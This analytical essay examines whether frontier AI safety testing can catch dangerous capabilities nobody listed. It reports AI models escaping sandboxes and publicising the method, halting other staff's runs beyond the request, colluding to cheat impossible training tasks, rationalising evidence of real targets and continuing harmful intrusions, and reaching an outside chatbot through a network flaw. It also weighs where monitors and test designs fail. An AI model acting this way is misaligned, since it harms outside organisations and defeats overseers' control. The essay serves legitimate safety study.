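If researchers look only at whole answers, the model seems hardly able to do the task and then to improve rapidly, even though its accuracy on individual digits rises steadily throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is reassuring about dangers that testers already know about. If a model had a 90 percent chance of completing each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network, it would take over the whole network about 3 percent of the time. With a 98 percent chance per step, it would succeed about 52 percent of the time. AISI can anticipate that rise because it counts the steps a model completes.

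Their explanation helps much less with an unlisted ability. AISI can count the steps because it chose the attack in advance. If nobody has thought of an attack, nobody is measuring gradual progress toward it. An attack that fails at its last step may also do little damage, so the first thing anyone notices could be a successful attack, even if the underlying skill had improved smoothly for years.

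Later work has also made it harder to dismiss every jump as a scoring effect. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues looked at training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that some abilities appear when the loss falls to a certain threshold, and that the threshold remains under smoother scoring. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which the ability to learn from text earlier in the prompt changed abruptly during training in every model with more than one layer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found sudden changes, though in much smaller models than the ones companies test for dangerous capabilities.

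Each side therefore seems to be right about some abilities. Du and colleagues' finding offers a little hope of an early warning, because companies measure loss throughout training. But a company can learn the loss at which an ability appears only by testing for that ability in models on both sides of the tipping point, and nobody will have done that for an ability they hadn't thought of.

Lu and colleagues argue instead that emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, many abilities depend on a few general skills, which supports the idea that abilities rise together. But a sudden improvement in one of those skills could then raise many abilities at once, including a dangerous ability and its early signs, leaving testers without the gap between the two that Barnett and Thiergart say they need. The more closely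 abilities are linked, the better testers can infer an unlisted ability from a listed one, but the warning may come too late to be of much use.

The argument about unlisted abilities doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. *Large Language Models and Emergence* notes that some researchers use "emergent" for any ability that a model wasn't explicitly trained to have, whether or not it appears suddenly. Step 4 requires only that models have such abilities. Sudden growth would mainly reduce the time a company has to react.

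OpenAI has acknowledged both problems. In September 2026, it wrote that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A month earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." He explained that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

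## Cases in which a capability surprised the testers

Tests can miss an unexpected ability, but that doesn't show how often they do, and few cases are public. In most of the known cases, testers had considered the right field but misjudged something else, usually how skilled the model would be or what it would do with its skill.

Four facts matter in each case: whether the field was on a list of dangers, whether testers expected the model to be that good in it, what revealed the ability, and whether it was revealed before release.

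### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had tested its models' hacking skills since February 2025, so it knew of the danger, but the level of skill surprised it. In March 2026, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In internal tests, the model almost never managed to write a working attack by itself.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on April 7, reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox flaws for which Opus had produced only two. If that figure comes from the 250-attempt test described earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 72 percent of its attempts.

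In an older internal test, Anthropic also has models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects and grades the damage on a five-level scale. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten targets.

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. So this is an example of a dangerous ability that nobody chose to create. Some improvement seems to have been easy to predict, because a model that learns to repair code has to learn what a fault looks like, and Opus could already find faults. But that wouldn't have told Anthropic that the success rate would go from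 almost nothing to most attempts in a single generation.

#### How Anthropic found it

Much of the evidence came from a fairly open search. Researchers gave the model a real program on a machine cut off from the internet and asked it, in a short paragraph, to find a security flaw. They didn't specify the kind of flaw, but they assigned each run a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that reviewers and automated testing had missed for 16 years.

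Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one the next morning. This widens the group of people who could cause harm.

Real software was also a good test because it contained flaws that nobody had reported. A model can score well on known flaws if it has memorized them from its training data.

Suitable public benchmarks came later. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote on May 22 that no public test of writing attacks had been hard enough when Anthropic released the model. Two had appeared since then:

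- ExploitBench, which OpenAI later used on Astra, has 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process with 21 of them. No other model did so even once with the same software around it, though one managed two with its developer's own software.
- ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in many programs. With two hours for each, Mythos Preview succeeded in the intended way on 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

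One of ExploitBench's builders recognized a plan the model had used. He had once discussed it with another expert, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Experts like these write the tests and set the passing marks, so their sense of what is feasible can limit what they test for.

Anthropic's existing crash test also showed the jump clearly, though, so open searching was not the only way to find it. Because the researchers asked for security flaws, the search could reveal an unexpected level of hacking skill but was unlikely to reveal a dangerous skill in chemistry or persuasion.

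#### How large the jump was

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the outside research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending that trend would have led testers to expect a model this good around November 2026. On the same score, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

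Some people had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI explains that several comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored near the maximum on some older benchmarks.

Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was much less sure about a model's ability to find them. At 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

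The jump in exploiting flaws was therefore real and large, while the jump in finding them may have been modest.

#### A restriction that no rule required

Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. It gave access to companies that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the program, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. It wanted these organizations to fix their software before similar models became common, which Cheng and colleagues expected to happen within 6 to 12 months.

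In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so no hacking score could have crossed one. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from the dangers the policy does cover was still low.

The restriction therefore depended on the judgment of the people in charge, who chose caution and gave up sales. Another company with the same policy and the same results could have sold the model to everyone without breaking its own rules. OpenAI was better placed in this respect when Astra reached a similar level in August, because it had already written down a Critical threshold for cyberattack.

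#### Reckless behavior inside the company

Mythos Preview's behavior also surprised Anthropic. Early signs of strong ability during training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it reviewed a model's behavior for 24 hours before widespread internal use. The early version passed, and staff began using it on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. Carlini and colleagues describe their search for software flaws as the work of "the past month", so most of it seems to have happened after staff had the model.

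Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a researcher asked the model to try to escape an isolated computer and send a message. It did both and, without being asked, also posted details of its method on public websites. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one test run, and it stopped everyone's similar runs as well, despite warnings to be careful.

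Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated audits had trouble imitating the kind of long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. In tests that isolated the model's choices, every version scored as safer than Opus 4.6. The added danger came mostly from the model's greater skill and from the freedom that staff gave it because it was usually reliable.

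That makes it hard to attribute this surprise to either kind of test. The tests of propensity and ability accurately showed that the model was usually well behaved and very capable, but they did not show Anthropic what it would do at its worst with real access to the company's systems.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, hacking tests caused real break-ins. OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face on July 21. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems during hacking exercises, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. The AISI incident described earlier also involved an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

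All these organizations were testing for hacking skill, so the field was on the list. Their mistakes were about the tests:

- OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated. It had not expected its models to find a way out through a flaw that nobody knew about.
- Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, misunderstood each other about internet access. The instructions told the models that they had none, when in fact they did. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company.
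- AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so the surprise there was how the model used it.

OpenAI had some warning in the weeks before the break-in. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and began working together to cheat, though nobody had told them to attack anything. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models were communicating in the same way again. In August, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

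#### What Anthropic got wrong the first time

OpenAI was surprised partly by its model's ability, since its chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model. Anthropic's cases mostly did not involve surprising abilities, because its models used simple, well-known techniques that any earlier test would have led the company to expect.

In its first account, in July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models' instructions described everything as a simulation, so the models arguably had reason to treat it as one. One model stopped when it identified its target as real.

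In September, Anthropic took back part of this. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had kept going when they might do harm. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

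Anthropic wrote that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It built one only after the incidents. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways in about 30 percent.

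Anthropic doesn't consider this a new kind of misbehavior. Its earlier system cards had described milder examples of both faults, including the reckless acts of Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore already knew about this kind of behavior but had misjudged how serious it could become.

#### Why nobody noticed sooner

The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs it had searched, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the 6. Anthropic searched all 141,006 runs only because OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in.

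The fourth incident happened in January, so it had been in the records for about seven months. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 when it learned what the models had done in their tests.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. A programmer can correct an ordinary software mistake, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected methods may have to replace them.

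The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and they say they test cryptographic ability to learn before release what a model can do. But cryptography isn't a separate entry in any of the three lists of dangers compared earlier. It fits under cyberattack, but a test of whether a model can find a flaw hidden in a computer network doesn't measure whether it can discover new mathematics.

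#### The earlier findings

Anthropic published its first results in this area on July 28, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One concerned HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody uses HAWK yet.

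The other main result was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher, but its discovery shows how testers can miss an ability. At first, the model made no serious attempt, answering that there was nothing easy to find because researchers had studied AES so thoroughly. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on this problem because they treat it as impossible, and later sent a few more messages asking for something new and difficult. Within days, the model had produced the main idea for the attack.

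If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic would have recorded a failure and a plausible explanation for it. The model took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

Anthropic also helped build CryptanalysisBench, a public benchmark for this skill, and announced it with the results, so a public benchmark came after the discovery, as also happened with hacking.

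#### Did the skill follow from general mathematical ability?

Anthropic largely answers yes for the July findings. It connects them with its models' research in mathematics. Earlier that month, Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Anthropic also writes that models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year before.

The December findings probably have the same origin, since the weaknesses are mathematical too. This is an inference, because the companies haven't explained how they made the findings. If it is correct, progress on problems with no obvious danger gave some warning of a dangerous skill, as one would expect if abilities rise together. Anthropic recognized the warning and asked in July how researchers should respond if a model broke a cipher with immediate real-world effects.

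#### What is not public

The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also say the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Beyond that, they have released very little:

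- Neither they nor the government will name the algorithms.
- According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, they have not said whether the weaknesses only undermine some of the mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely.
- They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Without knowing the methods, outsiders can't tell whether a planned test or an open-ended search revealed the weaknesses, or how surprised the companies were.

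The government's reaction suggests that the findings are serious. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

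Secrecy gives defenders time, but they have to guess what to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the labs stop AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work.

The companies learned about this ability by letting models try to break ciphers, so a halt on such attempts would keep them from finding out how good their next models are at it. Supporters of a halt argue that every success creates a secret worth stealing. The companies reply that labs outside America are doing research too, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Their argument is stronger if other labs are close behind, but that is hard to judge from outside those labs.

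### Two milder cases from 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including bad plans, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI explained afterwards that its usual tests and a trial with some users had gone well. A few of its expert testers had correctly sensed that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the good scores. Researchers had known for years about language models' propensity to flatter people, and OpenAI's own guidelines prohibited it.

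The other case involved o3, which OpenAI released the same month. Within days, users were asking it where ordinary photographs were taken, and its guesses were often surprisingly close. This could help a stalker find a person who had posted a picture from home. OpenAI had measured in 2023 whether an earlier model could name the city in a picture, so it knew about the ability in general, but its system card for o3 doesn't seem to have discussed the danger.

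A framework that covers only catastrophes omits a harm like this even if everyone at the company has thought of it. The o3 case is therefore weak evidence that testers lack imagination and better evidence that they can foresee a harm without testing for it.

### Surprises that nobody has discovered

The record contains only surprises that somebody discovered. It also leaves out most of the abilities that testers predicted correctly, since those rarely make news. So nobody can use these cases to calculate how often testing fails.

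The abilities in these cases were also easy to recognize, because a program crashed, an attack recovered a secret key, or a model named the right street. Flattery is harder to score, but millions of people were talking to GPT-4o and could notice it. In biology, finding out whether a model's unusual idea works might take months in a laboratory, and few people could legally try. The lack of a biological case on the list is therefore only weak evidence that no model has a surprising biological ability.

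After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million of its records. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that few other break-ins of this kind remain in those records. But the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a dangerous ability that a model showed without going online.

None of these cases involved a severe danger in a field that nobody had considered. This may be because the companies' lists are already good. It may also be because people notice surprises mainly in the fields they are watching, so an ability outside those fields would be the least likely to appear in a table like this one.

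| Case | Was the field on the list? | Was the level expected? | What revealed it | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | Yes, but with no threshold | No | Searches of real software and internal tests | Yes |
| Mythos Preview's reckless acts | Yes, as a behavior to test | No | Use by staff | Yes, but after internal use began |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | No | An outage gave a warning, then the break-in itself | Found in testing, after harm to an outsider |
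| Anthropic's four test incidents | Yes | The skill was, but the behavior was not | A search of old records | No, for at least two of the models |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Only as part of cyberattack | Partly | Tests of unreleased models, with methods withheld | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Known, but with no release test | No | Users | No |
| o3's skill with photographs | No, too mild for the framework | Unclear | Users | No |

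## Ways to find or contain capabilities that no one listed

A company that suspects its list of dangers is incomplete can search more widely before release. It can also plan ways to limit the harm from any ability the search misses.

### Searching before release

Four methods go beyond testing for listed dangers. They differ in how much people have to decide in advance:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What people still choose |
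|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming | A model, and people with time to explore it | Notes on surprising behavior | Who explores and what they try |
| Machine-made tasks | One model to invent tasks and one to attempt them | A list of tasks the second model can and can't do | The first tasks, the instructions and how to score |
| Comparison with another model | Two models and a large set of text or prompts | A list of differences | The text, and which differences to follow up |
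| Capability index | Scores on many benchmarks | One number and its trend | The benchmarks |

#### Open-ended red teaming

Open-ended red teamers follow up on whatever looks odd and record what they find. Testers can then turn a finding into a fixed test for later models.

Developers can widen the search by recruiting a more varied group of testers. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside red teamers explored versions of the model over several months. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, according to OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

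This kind of searching has found surprises. Much of the evidence about Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from a fairly open search, and a few of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about the flattering update to GPT-4o. The method works partly because people can recognize a danger they would not have predicted. A tester who wouldn't have thought to list "finds the street in a holiday photo" may still be startled when the model does it. But someone has to show the model the photo first, so the method still depends on what people think to try, even though it depends less on a list.

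Companies promise very little searching for unknown kinds of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including this one, on which every company scored between 0 and 10 percent. A score of 10 percent means that the framework barely mentions the idea. None of the twelve describes a process for finding such risks, though Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, suggest that red teaming may reveal new ones, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks".

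No company in the group handles unknown risks well enough to be worth copying. On most other subjects, a weak company could improve by copying a stronger one. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

The study scored written commitments, so companies may do more than their scores suggest. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the study didn't count work outside the framework. It also scored a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Still, a search that no framework requires will be easy to drop when a release is days away.

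#### Models that invent tasks for other models

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated much of this exploring. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks, and another, the "subject", attempts them. The same model can play both parts. The method repeats four steps:

1. The scientist gets a random sample of tasks from an archive. At first the archive holds only trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!"
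2. The scientist writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks its work for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. The scientist compares the new family with the most similar ones in the archive, and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. A program scores them if there is one right answer, and otherwise a model acts as judge. Tasks that the subject consistently solves count as capabilities, and those it consistently fails count as weaknesses. Both go into the archive.

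GPT-4o was used both to invent tasks and to attempt them. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. It solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues, which is impressive for a model of that time. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. These reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that the scoring detected. Overall, the automatic scoring was slightly too likely to count an attempt as a success, and it matched the reviewers' judgments less well on the hardest tasks. This weaker agreement is a drawback in a search for dangerous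 abilities, because the most important surprises are likely to involve hard tasks.

After 5,000 rounds, about 20 percent of the scientist's proposals were still new. The reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate implies that the search was far from finished. Yet Lu and colleagues got similar collections of tasks when they repeated the search from different random starting points.

That consistency could mislead a company, because getting the same answer from repeated searches may reflect the scientist model's tendencies as much as the subject's abilities. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 new tasks. Some were of a kind that GPT-4o hadn't proposed, such as designing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models for this reason.

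Later projects have developed parts of the idea:

- *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a subject into skills and then choose which to test next. In mathematics, it covered 78 skills with more than 8,500 tasks. A person still has to name the subject.
- *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups single failures into recurring patterns, which helps people understand a long list of results.
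- *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) also asks a model for "interestingly new" tasks, and makes later tasks depend on how difficult the earlier ones were.
- *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a questioner to find questions that a model for images and text gets wrong. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and explored 11 skills that no alternative had tried.

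The last of these depends least on what people can imagine. The questioner reached some of the newer skills only late in its training, after it had exploited the model's basic weaknesses, so its questions were shaped by results as well as by ideas from human writing. But it was trained to find failures. To find dangerous abilities, testers would have to reward it for the model's unexpected successes, and someone would have to define "unexpected". If they rewarded every success, the questioner could ask easy questions.

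None of these methods is ready to find something like Mythos Preview's hacking skill. Lu and colleagues tested only single exchanges of text, but an attack can take many steps on several machines. They also didn't tell their scientist model to look for dangerous capabilities, so a person would have to check the results for them. A scientist model that still refuses harmful requests would probably avoid the most worrying tasks, so testers might need a helpful-only version in that role too.

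#### Comparing a new model with another

If testers already know an older model fairly well, they can concentrate on what has changed in the new one. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tool programmers use to compare two versions of a file.

The simplest approach needs only the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A third model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a model summarized each group as a claim, such as "one model gives more dangerous advice." The researchers then tested the claims on 500 other prompts.

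They tried this on three pairs of models:

- One model had extra training on risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The method found the harmful advice. The claim applied to only 3.4 percent of the new prompts, about 17 of them, but identified the right model every time.
- Another had learned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. The method missed this completely, because the assumption never showed in the answers.
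- The third pair was two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method found changes that Google hadn't documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent.

Kempf and colleagues note that they can check the differences they find but can't tell which ones they missed. Their choice of prompts strongly affects which differences they find. Someone who compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on ordinary conversations might have noticed a new tone or layout, but would probably have missed a new ability to write working attacks on Firefox, because few ordinary users ask for them.

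Testers with more access can examine more than a model's answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. These probabilities can differ even on text unrelated to the behavior that changed between the models, so the method might catch a habit that never appears in the answers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare the internal activity of two models. They train a program to describe both models with a shared set of features, which are patterns of activity that often match a recognizable concept. They also reserve some features for each model alone. To find out what a reserved feature does, they strengthen or suppress it and see how the model's answers change.

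The method found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in an Alibaba model, one for American exceptionalism in a Meta model, and one in an OpenAI model that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Nobody had specified any of these features in advance. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the method found more of the 102 than earlier methods did. It usually raised more false alarms too, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider a good trade for a safety check.

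Of the search methods, this one depends least on what people can imagine, because they only have to interpret what it finds. But it can find only features that are active in the web pages and chats used to train the program. It may also be better at finding a new concept than a higher level of skill. For example, Opus 4.6 already had some idea of how to attack a browser. Mythos Preview was much better at it, and much of that improvement could lie in features the two models share.

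So far, these comparisons have found political leanings, changes in style and harmful advice, but no dangerous ability that testers had overlooked. The models compared were also much smaller than the ones companies test for severe dangers.

#### An index as an alarm

If abilities tend to rise together, a company can track one overall score and search longer for unlisted dangers when that score jumps unusually. Anthropic already has such a score, described earlier, and uses its trend to judge the pace of AI research. The jump with Mythos Preview shows that the score can also serve as a warning to search further.

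An alarm like this has to monitor models well before release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used data published by METR to compare the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to the public. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models scored about 5 points higher on average on Anthropic's index. By the time a model reaches the public, people inside the company may have been using its new abilities for months.

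OpenAI has proposed a warning system that depends less on which tasks testers choose. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on thresholds and to use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Almost any skill that helps with prediction can lower it, so testers don't have to list the skills first. Perplexity may miss abilities that a model gains from later training or from its tools.

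Neither kind of index can show testers what a model has learned to do. An ability that nobody imagined could improve the score slightly, but so could getting better at crossword puzzles. So an alarm is useful only if the company has time and people ready for another kind of search when it goes off.

### Limiting harm when the search fails

#### Release in stages

A company can let a few people use a model before everyone does, and stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI now divides this into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes what the company relies on at each stage:

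| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work | The model's trained good behavior, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | People and organizations use it widely | The model's trained good behavior, filters and later investigation |

The second stage is a big step because it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's source code and internal messages. In the third stage, OpenAI also reserves some abilities for vetted users, through a cybersecurity program called Daybreak and a life sciences program called Rosalind.

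Suppose a company releases a model in stages, and a dangerous ability appears in one session out of 100,000. An early trial of 10,000 sessions would have about a 10 percent chance of showing it. In a later stage of a million sessions, it would appear about ten times, and somebody might notice. If the company had opened the model to everyone at once, there might have been hundreds of such sessions before anyone reacted.

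This works only if early users behave somewhat like later ones. Vetted security experts are a safe first group, but for the same reason they won't show the company what a criminal would try.

#### Monitoring and incident reports

On September 20, a model that OpenAI was training found a mistake in the network settings during a search task and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. But the job kept running for another 2.5 hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

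So the company took far longer to decide how to respond than to detect the problem. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In late September, OpenAI also proposed that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. That rule alone might not have helped on September 20, because someone responded to the alert quickly.

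The main objection to monitoring is that it, too, targets dangers someone has already named. After release, OpenAI's investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, or copying the model's abilities into another model, and for cases where the model itself misbehaves. The pre-release tests are based on largely the same list. If nobody thought of a danger before release, the monitors may see it happen and have no reason to flag it.

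The objection is much weaker when monitors check for anything crossing a boundary. In the September leak, nobody needed to foresee that mistake in the settings, because a model in training should not have been contacting an outside chatbot by any route. OpenAI can set such a boundary around an isolated training job, but it can't easily do so for a public chatbot, where millions of people do unusual things for good reasons.

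A company could set its monitors to flag anything unusual, but this would produce many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions, 10 million sessions would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If ten of those sessions were dangerous and the monitor caught them all, staff would have to review about 1,000 alerts for each dangerous session. Monitoring also takes a good deal of computing power, though an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company won't pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

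Incident reports can reveal what monitors missed, because people harmed by a model can notice the harm without a list of dangers. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an automated attack on its systems. OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

Some laws now require reports of serious incidents. OpenAI's policy goes further in one respect by letting any employee propose that the company publish an incident. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The company also looks for cases itself. But incidents can be reported only after they happen, and two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing.

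#### Waiting before internal use

A fixed waiting period protects testing time from deadline pressure. annawang suggests that for at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90, staff should use a new model only for safety testing. The company would first send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so it couldn't test one version and use another. The wait would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. In an emergency, such as another model already doing damage, the auditor could let the company use one named version early.

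In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a published model of AI progress to estimate the effect of such waits. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, since researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait.

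Gould and Bostock meant this estimate as a criticism, because Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain a year or two. But it is fairly good news for someone who mainly wants time to search for unknown abilities. If the estimate is right, two months of extra testing for each model would take about four months in all.

Waiting doesn't find anything by itself, though. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview gave no warning of its reckless acts, and another 59 days of the same tests might not have either. It would be better to use the time to give the model realistic work in an isolated environment, with testers looking for behavior they didn't expect.

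In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that a company use a model to build its successor only after the public has used the model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to create a more powerful one. Brinton similarly wants companies to use only released models in their research.

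Millions of users would find things that testers miss, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery and o3's skill with photographs. Patel wants companies to build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks before release, but those safeguards cover known dangers, and the plan would expose everyone to the unknown ones. The plan works much better for surprises that a company can reverse within days than for one that could start an epidemic.

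#### Safety cases

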